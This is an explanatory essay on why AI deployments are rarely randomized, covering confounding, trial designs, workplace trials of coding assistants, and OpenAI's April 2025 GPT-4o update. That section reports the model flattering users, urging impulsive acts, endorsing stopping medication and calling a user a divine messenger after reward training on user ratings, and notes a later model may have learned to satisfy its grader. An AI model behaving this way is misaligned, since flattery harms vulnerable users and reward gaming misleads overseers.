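# Why organizations rarely randomize AI deployments, and what that costs safety evidence

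## What random assignment adds to evidence about AI

A randomized controlled trial (RCT) is a study that randomly assigns some people to get a treatment and others to a control group, which does not get it during the comparison. The method is standard in medicine and common in economics. In studies of artificial intelligence, the treatment may be access to a chatbot, a new version of a model, or a safety measure. A safety measure is a change intended to reduce harm, such as a filter, a warning, an age check or retraining.

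AI companies routinely run A/B tests, which are RCTs that randomly assign users to different versions of a digital product. Yet when these companies launch a new system or safety measure, they usually give it to everyone at once, to volunteers, or to customers they have vetted. They seldom publish randomized tests of whether a product harms people or whether a safeguard protects them. Most evidence about harm is therefore observational deployment data: usage logs, surveys, incident reports and case reports from systems in ordinary use. The obvious analysis, comparing heavy AI users with light ones, can give badly wrong results.

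### The treatment effect

Take a person who starts talking to a chatbot every evening and is depressed six months later. To learn whether the chatbot contributed, one would need to know how the same person would have felt after the same six months without it. The treatment effect is the difference between the two outcomes:

treatment effect = outcome with the system − outcome without it

A person either spent their evenings with the chatbot or did not, so we can observe only one of the two outcomes, and no amount of data about that person supplies the other. In *Statistics and Causal Inference* (1986), the statistician Paul Holland called this the "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference". He also stressed that an effect is always relative to some alternative. The effect of the chatbot has no definite value until someone specifies whether the alternative is an older version, a human counsellor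 or an evening of television.

Researchers usually estimate a system's average effect instead of its effect on each person. They compare the average outcome of people who use the system with that of people who don't. The difference is a valid estimate only if the two groups would have had similar outcomes under the same conditions.

### Why comparing users with non-users misleads

Perlis, Gunning and colleagues surveyed 20,847 people in spring 2025 for *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (2026). About 10% used AI daily, and their odds of at least moderate depression were roughly 30% higher than other respondents'. The link remained after the researchers adjusted for age, income, education and social media use. But they wrote that their results were equally consistent with AI use causing depression, depression leading people to use AI, or neither.

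Some evidence supports the suspicion that distress comes first. Another survey of US adults, *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI*, found that respondents with moderate to severe symptoms of depression or anxiety had 1.7 times the odds of using AI for mental health support. Some link is expected, since people without symptoms have less need of support. Still, a company that studies its most devoted users may be seeing many people who were already unwell.

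This problem is called confounding. The compared groups differ in something other than the treatment, and that difference also affects the outcome. An invented example shows how large the problem can be. In a population of 100,000 people, 10% are vulnerable, perhaps because of an earlier illness. Over a year, 5% of the vulnerable people and 0.5% of everyone else suffer a harm such as a mental health crisis. AI has no effect on either rate, but 60% of the vulnerable people choose to use a chatbot heavily, compared with 20% of everyone else.

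The 24,000 heavy users then include 6,000 vulnerable people, of whom 300 come to harm, and 18,000 others, of whom 90 do. That makes 390 cases, or 1.63%. The 76,000 light users include 4,000 vulnerable people, of whom 200 come to harm, and 72,000 others, of whom 360 do. That makes 560 cases, or 0.74%. An analyst with the usage logs and a count of crises would correctly report that heavy users suffer harm at 2.2 times the rate of light users, even though the AI caused none of the harm.

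Holland put the general point as a sum. If the effect is the same for everyone, then

observed gap = treatment effect + gap that would have existed anyway

In the example the observed gap is 0.89 percentage points, the treatment effect is zero, and the rest of the sum is vulnerability.

Confounding can even reverse the apparent sign of an effect. Suppose the chatbot prevented a quarter of the harm among its heavy users. Their rate would fall to 1.22%, which is still 1.65 times the rate among light users, so a helpful product would look dangerous. Hernán and Robins (2020), in the standard textbook *Causal Inference*, describe a hypothetical study in which aspirin halves the risk of death, yet people who take it die more often because doctors prescribe it to patients at high risk. Daily AI users in the survey by Perlis and colleagues were richer and better educated than the rest, and such advantages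 could instead hide a real harm.

In the invented case, an analyst who knew which people were vulnerable could compare heavy and light users within each group. The gap would disappear, because heavy and light users suffer harm at the same rate, 5% among the vulnerable and 0.5% among the others. In practice, it is hard to know which differences between users to account for, and a chatbot company rarely has their medical histories. Perlis and colleagues adjusted for many factors but could not rule out confounding from psychiatric diagnoses that predated people's use of AI.

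### How assignment by chance repairs the comparison

If a coin toss decides which of the 100,000 people get the chatbot, vulnerability doesn't affect who gets it. Each group of about 50,000 therefore contains about 5,000 vulnerable people.

| Comparison | People | Vulnerable | Harmed | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose heavy use | 24,000 | 6,000 | 390 | 1.63% |
| Chose light use | 76,000 | 4,000 | 560 | 0.74% |
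| Chance gave them the chatbot | 50,000 | about 5,000 | about 475 | 0.95% |
| Chance gave them no chatbot | 50,000 | about 5,000 | about 475 | 0.95% |

When a coin flip decides the groups, the ratio falls from 2.2 to about 1, the true value. Researchers don't need to know who is vulnerable, or even that vulnerability matters, because the coin spreads loneliness, bereavement, income and every other trait across the two groups in the same way, including traits no researcher has thought of. Hernán and Robins call such groups exchangeable, meaning that the expected result would have been the same if the staff had mixed up the labels and treated the other group.

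Even with random assignment, the two groups in this example would typically differ by around thirty cases by chance. That is trivial beside the false gap that appears when people choose for themselves whether to use the chatbot, but it is a serious problem if the real effect is small. Suppose the chatbot raised the rate among the vulnerable from 5% to 6%. The treated group would then have about 525 cases and the untreated group 475, and chance could easily obscure that difference. Studying rare harms therefore requires very large experiments.

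*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a 21-day trial that randomly assigned 183 participants either to chat with Replika, a companion chatbot, or to play word games. According to the summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness or on relationships with other people. A trial this small and short cannot rule out rare or slow harms. The researchers also found that participants who saw the chatbot as more humanlike reported larger effects on their interactions with people. The evidence for this finding is weaker than for the main result, because participants were not randomly assigned to see the chatbot as humanlike.

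An average effect can also hide opposite effects on different people. Hernán and Robins imagine a family of twenty in which ten would die with a heart transplant and ten would die without one. The average effect is zero, yet the transplant would kill six members and save six others. A chatbot that comforted some users and harmed as many others would likewise show no average effect, and a trial would detect the harm only if its designers thought to examine the right subgroup and recruited enough people in it.

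### The effect of an offer

A company can decide who gets access to a system, but it can't easily make people use it. Researchers therefore usually estimate the intention-to-treat effect, which is the average effect of being offered access. They compare everyone who got the offer with everyone who did not, whether or not they used the system.

Analysis by assignment counts even people who never opened the product as treated, because people choose whether to use it and comparing them by use would bring confounding back. Suppose, in the coin-toss example, that 60% of the vulnerable people and 20% of the others in the treated group become heavy users. An analyst who compared only these heavy users with the whole control group would find harm rates of 1.63% and 0.95%, a ratio of 1.7, even though the trial was properly randomized and the product was harmless.

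*Causal Inference with LLM and AI Systems*, a set of lecture notes, simulates a customer support organization that gives a random half of its 12,000 support agents access to an AI drafting assistant. Of the agents given access, 73% use the assistant, as do 37% of the others, who presumably get it another way. Giving agents access raises the share of cases they resolve at first contact by 5 percentage points. A direct comparison of users with non-users shows a 23-point difference, because experienced agents and agents with easier cases use the assistant more.

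The intention-to-treat effect estimates what happens when an organization makes a tool available, so it is the relevant number for deciding whether to launch. It requires more caution as evidence of safety. In the simulation, the offer changed the behaviour of only about 36% of the agents, and averaging over all the agents diluted the effect on that group. A harm limited to people who use a product is diluted in the same way, so a small intention-to-treat effect is compatible with a large effect on a minority. Researchers can estimate the effect on those whose use depended on the offer by dividing by the difference in use (here 5 points divided by 0.36, or about 14 points), but they must assume that the offer matters only through use and drives nobody away from the tool.

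### Forms of randomization in a launch

Chance can enter a launch at several points, and an organization that cannot randomize individual users may still be able to randomize something else.

| Chance decides | Example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| which users get the system | Half of all accounts receive the new version | Users influence one another |
| which teams or sites get it | Twenty of forty clinics receive a note-writing tool | The trial needs many sites |
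| which tasks allow it | A programmer may use AI on a random half of assignments | Skills and habits carry over between tasks |
| when each group gets it | A lottery sets the order in which regional offices join | The comparison ends when the last office joins |
| who keeps the old version | 2% of users go without a new feature for a year | The control group is small and misses any benefit |

Whether to randomize individuals or groups depends largely on how much one person's treatment spills over onto others. If half the members of a team have an AI assistant, they may pass its output to colleagues in the control group, which makes the two groups more alike. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) advises researchers to match the unit of randomization to the pattern of spillover, which often means assigning whole teams or classes together. But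 this reduces the effective sample size. For many purposes, a trial that randomizes forty clinics has forty participants, however many patients they treat. And as *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact* (2025) points out, a researcher who partners with only one organization may have just one group, and so nothing to randomize.

Randomizing tasks works for studying speed or error, where each task has its own result, but not for studying loneliness or dependence, which develop in a person over months.

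In a staggered rollout, groups get the system at different times. Many organizations already do this for practical reasons, but the rollout is randomized only if chance sets the order. If the most enthusiastic offices go first, an early improvement may be due as much to their enthusiasm as to the software, and analysts must use weaker methods such as difference-in-differences. Drawing lots for the order requires little sacrifice when every group will eventually get the system.

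A holdback group is a randomly chosen set of users who keep the old version after everyone else has moved to the new one. It is the best of these forms of random assignment for measuring slow effects, because the company can keep comparing the two groups long after launch. In any of these forms, the treatment may change if the developer updates the model partway through the study, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends fixing the version until the study ends.

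### Four questions about safety

People who ask whether an AI system is safe may have quite different questions in mind, and randomization helps with only some of them.

Measuring how common a harm is means counting cases, which requires no control group. In the invented example, the rate is 0.95% a year whether AI caused all of the cases or none. The count does require a sound definition of the harm and a sample that resembles the whole body of users, and both are hard to get. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists measuring the prevalence and severity of emerging risks among the gaps in the evidence.

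A deployment experiment, meaning a randomized controlled trial among real users of a live system, is best suited to showing whether the AI causes a harm. The result holds for the people, AI version and period studied, and for harms frequent enough to show up in the experiment.

**Does a safety measure reduce harm?** A deployment experiment can answer this too, often with fewer objections, because everyone keeps the product and the experiment randomizes only the safety measure, such as a reminder to take a break. A measure can also reduce harm that the AI did not cause. In the invented example, the chatbot harms nobody, but a message directing distressed users to a crisis line might still prevent some of the 950 cases. Measures against deliberate misuse are harder to test because a user who meets a filter on one account can open another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that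 evidence on how well safeguards work in real use is limited.

A deployment experiment cannot settle whether a model could cause severe harm in future. An attack with a biological weapon, for example, may need only one malicious user among millions, and it would affect the control group as well. Nor could researchers acceptably wait for such an attack in order to study it. Developers instead test what a model can do, usually before release, and several have published frameworks that tie the results to action. For example, if a model could meaningfully help a novice make and use a biological weapon, the developer commits to stronger security, controls on deployment and real-time monitoring. Random assignment is useful here too. In human uplift studies, researchers randomly give some participants access to AI and withhold it from others, then compare how well the two groups perform a task relevant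 to the danger. This measures how much the model adds to a person's abilities under test conditions, but not how many people would use those abilities to cause harm.

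## What is randomized today, and what those tests measure

Randomized trials of AI are becoming more common. Many economists publicly register a trial before they run it. *AI RCTs Are Booming*, a 2026 note from the Center for Global Development, a think tank, counts the entries in two registries, one run by the American Economic Association and one for development economics. Of the 10,214 trials registered there since 2019, 739 involve AI. AI's share of new registrations was about one in thirty less than four years ago and is now on course for one in five.

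This count defines AI trials broadly. The CGD researchers searched the descriptions for terms such as "machine learning", "chatbots" and "facial recognition", and for product names such as Claude and Gemini. A trial of cash transfers could therefore count if its description mentions using machine learning just to analyse the results. Economists may also have become more diligent about registering trials, which would help explain why total registrations rose from just under 1,000 in 2019 to about 1,650 in 2024, but would not by itself raise AI's share. The boom is probably real, though its size depends on the keywords used.

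More than half of the AI-related trials concern behaviour, education or labour. In one trial, which CGD singles out for its speed, Fab AI and Google DeepMind tested a guided learning tool on more than 1,700 junior secondary mathematics students in Sierra Leone. After eight weeks the students had gained 0.26 standard deviations, enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. An AI laboratory can evidently take part in a randomized trial when the trial tests whether its product helps.

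Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, promised a $200 million research fund in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. In July, it confirmed the sum in *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026) and said the fund would pay for large RCTs, ambitious pilots and evaluations of existing programs, mostly at $5 million to $30 million each. The share for RCTs is not fixed, because Anthropic also wants pilots on questions where it thinks trials alone would add little. The fund's five priorities are economic: AI in the workplace, retraining, income support, workers' stakes in AI-driven growth, and public investment. A researcher could use the fund to randomize how firms introduce AI to their teams. Anthropic welcomes proposals outside the five priorities, but none of them covers whether a chatbot harms its users or whether a filter prevents misuse.

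None of this shows much about how companies launch products. The registries show what share of trials involve AI, but the claim that organizations rarely randomize deployments is about what share of AI launches include a randomized comparison, and nobody keeps a register of launches. Academics could run twice as many AI trials while every company kept releasing new models to everyone at once. The registries also miss most of companies' own randomized tests, since product teams have little reason to list an A/B test in an economics registry.

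### Randomization inside companies

OpenAI bought Statsig for its A/B testing software, which OpenAI was already relying on to develop its products (*Vijaye Raji to become CTO of Applications with acquisition of Statsig*, 2025). A later OpenAI job advertisement, *Engineering Manager, Core Experimentation*, describes the Statsig team's work as on the "critical path" for decisions by product, engineering and research staff.

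Statsig's software also manages feature flags, which are switches that turn a feature on for some accounts and off for others. A company can use the same switch for a gradual launch or an A/B test. To turn the launch into a test, it has to choose the accounts at random and record the same outcomes in both groups. A company with this software can easily randomize a change to a chatbot, so technical difficulty does not explain why it publishes so few randomized tests of harm.

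Companies readily run small tests to answer commercial questions. When a coding tool disappeared from the description of one of Anthropic's cheaper subscriptions, the company's head of growth, Amol Avasare, called the change a "small test on ~2% of new prosumer signups", the technology site The Decoder reported. If Anthropic chose those customers at random, it had a proper control group for a question about pricing.

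No survey appears to have published how often other organizations compare AI with a control group. Surveys of firms mostly ask managers what effects they have seen. In a survey described in the National Bureau of Economic Research's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*, about 90% of firms reported that AI had had no impact on their employment over the past three years. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 734 executives about productivity and jobs. To answer such questions, executives must judge what would have happened without AI, which they can do without a control group. The belief that organizations rarely randomize therefore rests on what they disclose about their launches, and the record of those disclosures is fairly good for the largest laboratories but thin for everyone else.

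### Who gets a new system first

The simplest launch gives the new version to everyone. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, with GPT-5. Some users objected so strongly that the company soon restored the old model for paying subscribers. OpenAI (2026) said some of them had wanted more time to move their work over. By January 2026 only 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still chatted with GPT-4o on a given day, according to a Wall Street Journal article republished by To Vima.

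These users chose to keep the old model, so they aren't a randomized holdback group. They paid at least $20 a month and picked GPT-4o from a submenu for each new chat, many of them because they felt attached to it. A random 0.1% of users would have made a far better comparison group and could still have included hundreds of thousands of people. A serious objection is that a company would struggle to justify keeping randomly chosen people on a model it considers riskier, and OpenAI officials said internally that they had found GPT-4o's potential for harm difficult to contain.

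Other launches go to paying customers first, as OpenAI's release of GPT-5.2 did in December 2025, according to Reuters in *OpenAI launches GPT‑5.2 AI model after 'code red' to counter Google competition* (2025). Subscribers probably use the product more, and more often for work, than people on the free plan, so comparing the two groups during the early period would be confounded.

Developers may give a model to their own staff before any customer. OpenAI gave its employees GPT-6 Astra, its most capable broadly released model at the time, weeks before the public launch in September 2026. Employers that buy AI tools often introduce them division by division, and Microsoft did not assign access at random when it rolled out coding agents in 2026. Companies also recruit volunteers for early testing, who help find faults but tend to be unusually interested in the product.

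In 2026, developers usually release their most capable models to vetted users first. GPT-6 Astra went first to a limited set of organizations in OpenAI's Daybreak Access program, with paying ChatGPT customers and developers to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI kept the strongest cybersecurity capabilities for a small group of trusted testers. In June, at the US government's request, OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 only to trusted partners (Fortune, 2026). It released the model broadly 13 days later, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

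Anthropic sorts its customers in a way that superficially resembles a trial of a safeguard. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Claude Mythos 5.2 and Claude Fable 5.2, both current in late 2026, are the same underlying model. Most customers get Fable, which has safeguards that block or limit its performance in risky areas of cybersecurity and biology. Vetted cyberdefenders and life scientists can apply for Mythos. Anthropic used the same arrangement for the previous generation, lifting some safeguards for a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers.

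One group uses the model with the safeguards, and another, the Mythos customers, uses it with fewer of them. If attempted attacks were rarer among Mythos customers, that would not show that the safeguards cause attacks. Anthropic gave Mythos only to organizations it had reason to trust, so the comparison is confounded.

Companies have good reason to vet users before giving them the unrestricted version of a model that can help people break into well-protected computer systems, but they could still randomize access among applicants who pass. Anthropic extended Project Glasswing, its early-access program for defenders, to about 150 more organizations. If it had randomly assigned them to two waves, it could have measured how much the model helped defenders find and fix security flaws. The result would have provided little evidence about attackers, whom the vetting is meant to exclude. The control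 group would also have lasted only two weeks if the second wave had followed the first as quickly as general access to GPT-5.6 followed its preview.

### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

An A/B test before launch did not stop OpenAI from releasing a markedly more sycophantic version of GPT-4o in April 2025. The updated model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

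The problem began in training, where OpenAI scores a model's responses with several reward signals and adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. For this update, it added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, which users sometimes use to reward agreement. OpenAI believes that this signal, together with other changes that had each looked beneficial alone, weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

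Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, reconstructed the decision for the New York Times from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers built many candidate versions of the update and kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. The tests included offline evaluations, in which a model answers a fixed set of prompts on subjects such as mathematics and coding. The results generally looked good, even on personality and behaviour. The safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, though OpenAI also checked answers about suicide and health. No check before launch specifically measured sycophancy.

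The finalists then went into an A/B test with a small number of users. In such tests, OpenAI usually measures thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two responses shown side by side, and patterns of use. Four employees told the reporters that users preferred the responses of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, had brought in a measurement company in early 2023 to track how often people used the product, which some colleagues resisted. By April 2025, the rate at which people came back each day or week had become an important measure of success.

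HH also had to pass a "vibe check", in which experienced staff talk to a model and judge how it behaves. Members of the Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH felt off because it was too eager to prolong the conversation and praised users excessively. According to three employees, the team opened a Slack channel to discuss its sycophancy. OpenAI acknowledges that some expert testers found the behaviour slightly off but says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. Both accounts could be accurate if the team's discussion took place outside the formal test, but OpenAI's makes the warning seem less clear.

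OpenAI had good metrics for the update, but a few experts were uneasy about it. The company launched it because the users who had tried it responded well.

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24 and finished the next day. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million. Users complained immediately. One had jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the model said it had potential. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects more worrying reports from users, including that the model endorsed a decision to stop taking medication and told one person they were a divine messenger. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began fully restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

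Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote at the time that the "last couple of" updates had made the model too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that that previous version, known as GG, was one of them. OpenAI did not want to go back further and lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

The company publicly promised to treat problems with model behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good, and to give more weight to hands-on testing. It added sycophancy evaluations to its launch process and said it would improve its A/B experiments. It also planned an optional "alpha" phase in which interested users would try some models early. These volunteers might well have noticed HH's flattery, but they could not show how the model affects ordinary users, because people who volunteer to critique a chatbot are unlikely to be typical of those who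 confide in it.

### What the A/B test measured

Neither account suggests a problem with the random assignment. The test appears to have correctly shown that people who got HH liked it more and came back more often. But a randomized test can reveal effects only on recorded outcomes, and the outcomes OpenAI chose had three weaknesses.

The metrics in OpenAI's A/B tests overlapped with the training. OpenAI had trained HH partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and then used the same kind of rating to judge it. According to To Vima, people involved in training GPT-4o told the Wall Street Journal that the company had also shown users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and trained updates on their preferences. The A/B tests also measured which of two answers users preferred. If users tend to reward flattery, training on their ratings produces more of it, and a test based on their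 ratings then scores the added flattery as an improvement.

HH's higher return rate was ambiguous. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) defended tracking returns on the grounds that people come back to a useful product. That is reasonable for most software, but people also come back to something they have grown dependent on. The higher rate could have meant that HH was a better assistant, that people used it more compulsively, or some of each. The test may therefore have picked up a sign of the problem, which OpenAI interpreted as a good result.

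The comparison also depended on its baseline because, as Holland argued, an effect is always relative to some alternative. If OpenAI compared HH with GG, the default at the time, the test could only show how the two differed. Any harm GG was already causing would have appeared in both groups and cancelled out.

OpenAI could have measured the other outcomes below. Some require only the text of the replies, while others require following people over time.

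| Outcome | How to measure it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery | Grade a random sample of replies from each version | Graders may disagree about what counts |
| Agreement with false claims | Ask the same question with opposite opinions attached | Test prompts may not resemble real chats |
| Replies to people in distress | Grade chats that mention delusions or stopping medication | Such chats are private and uncommon |
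| Extreme use | Compare the share of people who chat for many hours a day | Some heavy use is ordinary work |
| Later judgment | Ask users weeks afterwards whether the advice was good | Many people will not answer |
| Wellbeing | Survey both groups about loneliness and time with others | The effect may take months to appear |

Grading replies would probably have been enough to reveal HH's sycophancy. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of GG's replies were flattering and 20% of HH's were. A sample of 400 replies from each version would show a gap about four times as large as the standard error, the typical size of a chance difference. Sycophancy was common, unlike mental health crises, so even a small test had enough users to detect it. Anthropic had already developed an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022, and OpenAI's own written guidelines told its models not to flatter users.

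OpenAI showed that sycophancy can be measured in A/B tests when it graded a random sample of replies from early tests of GPT-5, before the model's launch in August 2025. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that sycophancy was less prevalent with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o, by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. In the offline evaluation, which used fixed prompts, the sycophancy score fell 64%, from 0.145 to 0.052, roughly in line with the results from real traffic.

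These are among the few published figures from an AI laboratory's A/B test that bear on safety. OpenAI reported the relative fall in sycophancy but not the underlying rates, so the drop could have been from 10% of replies to 3% or from 1% to 0.3%. The company had also used a sycophancy score as a reward when it trained GPT-5. If a similar grader produced the A/B figures, part of the improvement may show only that the model had learned to satisfy the grader.

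A more basic limit is that OpenAI measured the model's replies, not the state of its users. Its later safety tests mostly do the same. In October 2025 OpenAI added tests for unhealthy emotional reliance, which grade what the model writes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes evaluations built from deliberately difficult conversations on subjects such as self-harm, and the company warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. OpenAI also monitors these subjects after launch. Such tests can show that a new model handles hard conversations better than the old one, but not how many people are better off as a result.

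Evidence of how chatbots affect people comes mainly from individual cases. The New York Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. The Human Line Project, a support group, has compiled about 300 cases of delusions linked to chatbots, most of them involving GPT-4o. These reports give strong reason for concern, and some of the transcripts are damning on their own. But GPT-4o was the default model of the most popular chatbot for much of the period, so it would appear in many cases even if it were no more dangerous than its rivals. To estimate how many crises it caused, OpenAI would have had to run a much larger A/B test and track the mental health of people in both groups for weeks or months.

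## Randomized trials of AI assistance at work

Several employers have given an AI tool to a random part of their staff and compared the results, a kind of experiment that chatbot companies rarely publish. Employers already decide who gets which tools, and researchers can count records of work, such as finished tasks or minutes spent on a document. Most of these trials tested whether a tool was worth having and recorded errors or other harm mainly as a secondary outcome.

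The results also go out of date quickly. The largest trials tested products from 2022 to 2025 that suggested lines of code or answered questions in a chat window. Coding agents in late 2026 carry out long tasks largely by themselves, so the older figures are weak evidence of how much current tools help. The trials remain a good guide to what happens when a company tries to keep a control group.

### GitHub Copilot at three companies

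*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combines experiments at Microsoft, the consulting firm Accenture and an unnamed Fortune 100 electronics manufacturer. All three tested the 2022–23 version of GitHub Copilot, which suggested code as developers typed. Two of the six researchers work at Microsoft, which owns Copilot.

The companies ran the experiments to decide whether or how widely to adopt the tool, and shared the data afterwards. Nobody registered an analysis plan in advance, so the researchers had more freedom than usual to choose their methods.

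Microsoft began its Copilot trial in September 2022, almost three months before the release of ChatGPT. It emailed an invitation to sign up to a random half of 1,746 developers, mostly in the United States. It randomized 616 of the developers individually and the other 1,130 by team. Only 8.5% of the invited group signed up in the first two weeks. Two reminders in February 2023 raised this to 42.5%. But AI coding tools were becoming well known by then, and developers in the control group started asking for Copilot, some because they worked on AI products. Microsoft gave them access in April, earlier than planned and only weeks after the two groups began to differ substantially in their use of the tool.

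Accenture's trial ran from July to December 2023 in its Southeast Asian offices. The company assigned 61% of 320 developers to the treatment group, offered them training and asked managers to encourage them to use the tool. More than 60% of the group adopted it. The control group got access after five months, as planned.

This was Accenture's second attempt. It had started a trial in April 2023 and abandoned it after laying off 19,000 employees that month, including 42% of the trial's participants. In an online appendix, Cui and colleagues analyse the 204 developers who remained. The layoffs had hit both groups about equally, but Microsoft had not logged all the data on who used Copilot. They estimate a 39% fall in completed tasks, with a standard error of 37 percentage points, which is compatible with anything from a very large fall to a moderate increase.

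The manufacturer's managers would not postpone Copilot for long, so the company randomized the order in which it invited teams to use the tool. It invited all 3,054 developers in weekly batches during September and October 2023. The first teams had Copilot about six weeks before the last, and there was no control group once the last teams had it.

### Why 4,867 developers gave a noisy answer

The main outcome was the number of pull requests each developer completed per week. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues usually review before accepting. Cui and colleagues estimate that using Copilot raised the number by 26.08% across the three companies, with a standard error of 10.3 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 46%, which is wide for a study of 4,867 people.

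The pooled figure is an average that gives more weight to the more precise estimates. The last column below follows from the standard errors.

| Company | Developers analysed | Effect of using Copilot | Standard error | Weight in the pooled figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1,521 | +27% | 13 points | 64% |
| Accenture | 316 | +18% | 19 points | 30% |
| Manufacturer | 3,030 | +54% | 43 points | 6% |

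The manufacturer supplied 62% of the developers but only 6% of the weight, because its comparison was so short. Accenture had about a tenth as many developers as the manufacturer but five times the weight.

Developers' output also varies widely. Before the experiment, developers at Microsoft completed an average of 0.86 pull requests a week, with a standard deviation of 1.49, and in most weeks a given developer completed none. A 26% increase in that average is one extra pull request every four or five weeks, which is hard to detect amid so much variation.

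Low take-up made this worse. Cui and colleagues report that during the first 29 weeks at Microsoft, the intention-to-treat effect was a 3.9% increase in pull requests, with a standard error of 3.8 points. Dividing by the difference in use between the groups, which works out to an average of about 0.18 over those weeks, raises the estimate to 22% but also raises the standard error to 22 points. The researchers got the more precise figures in the table by giving more weight to periods when the groups differed most in their use of the tool, such as March 2023.

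The 26% therefore describes developers who adopted Copilot because their employer offered it. The effect of the offer itself was much smaller, at 4.7% for Microsoft and Accenture combined. The standard error was 3.6 points, so this effect could easily be due to chance. Take-up later rose well above its early level, which would bring the two figures closer together.

The same data show what the companies might have concluded without randomization. A difference-in-differences analysis, which compares the change in output among developers who adopted the tool with the change among those who had not, gave an effect of 8% at Microsoft and 53% at Accenture. The randomized estimates were 27% and 18%. These are too noisy to show exactly how wrong the other method was, but its estimate was too low at Microsoft and too high at Accenture, so no simple correction would have fixed both.

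Cui and colleagues had only indirect evidence about errors. Demirer told MIT Sloan, in Walsh's *How generative AI affects highly skilled workers*, that the researchers had no access to the code and so could not evaluate its quality. At Microsoft, the share of reviewers who approved a pull request rose by about 10% among Copilot users, while other signs of quality showed no clear change. At Accenture, the share of builds (attempts to turn the code into a working program) that succeeded fell by 17%, with a standard error of 7 points, possibly because developers were accepting suggestions and running them to see whether they worked.

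They also had no data on security flaws. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (Lobentanzer, 2026) cites an analysis that flagged security issues in 33% of Copilot's Python snippets and 25% of its JavaScript snippets. Those rates are worrying, but in other work the paper cites, Copilot reproduced known vulnerabilities about a third of the time and still did better than developers without it. A company could have determined whether the assistant made its own code more or less secure by running a security scanner on the work of both groups.

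### METR's trial with experienced developers

Counting pull requests can also mislead because a developer with an AI tool may split the same job into more pieces or write longer code to do it, making output appear to rise. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, avoided this problem in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* by fixing the tasks before randomizing them.

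METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. METR then used a simulated coin toss to decide whether AI was allowed on each task. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were leading models in the first half of 2025.

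METR randomized tasks, so each developer worked under both conditions and differences in skill between developers mattered much less than in the Microsoft trial. METR could therefore detect an effect with only sixteen volunteers, although that is a narrow basis for conclusions about programmers in general.

The developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. Allowing AI made tasks take 19% longer, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 2% to 40%. The raw difference was 34%, but the AI-allowed tasks happened to be slightly harder according to the developers' own forecasts, and the 19% estimate corrects for that.

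The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterward they believed it had cut it by 20%. On these averages, a job that took an hour without AI would take about 71 minutes with it, but the developer would think it had taken 48. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a 39% saving and machine learning researchers 38%.

This is a serious problem for companies that judge AI tools by asking staff. The developers had timed their own work on every task and still got the direction of the effect wrong. Executives who estimate AI's effect on a whole firm, as in the survey by Baslandze and colleagues, have a harder job and less direct experience of the work. Doctors seem to have similar trouble. Lobentanzer describes a study of 252 physicians using AI to write notes, in which 86.5% thought they spent less time on documentation. The physicians' impressions showed no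 overall association with the measured change in time.

Screen recordings give some idea of where the time went. With AI, the developers spent less of their time writing code and searching for information, and more prompting the tool, waiting for it and checking its output. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. The slowdown was larger on tasks they already knew well, though Becker and colleagues caution that the trial was too small to confirm such differences.

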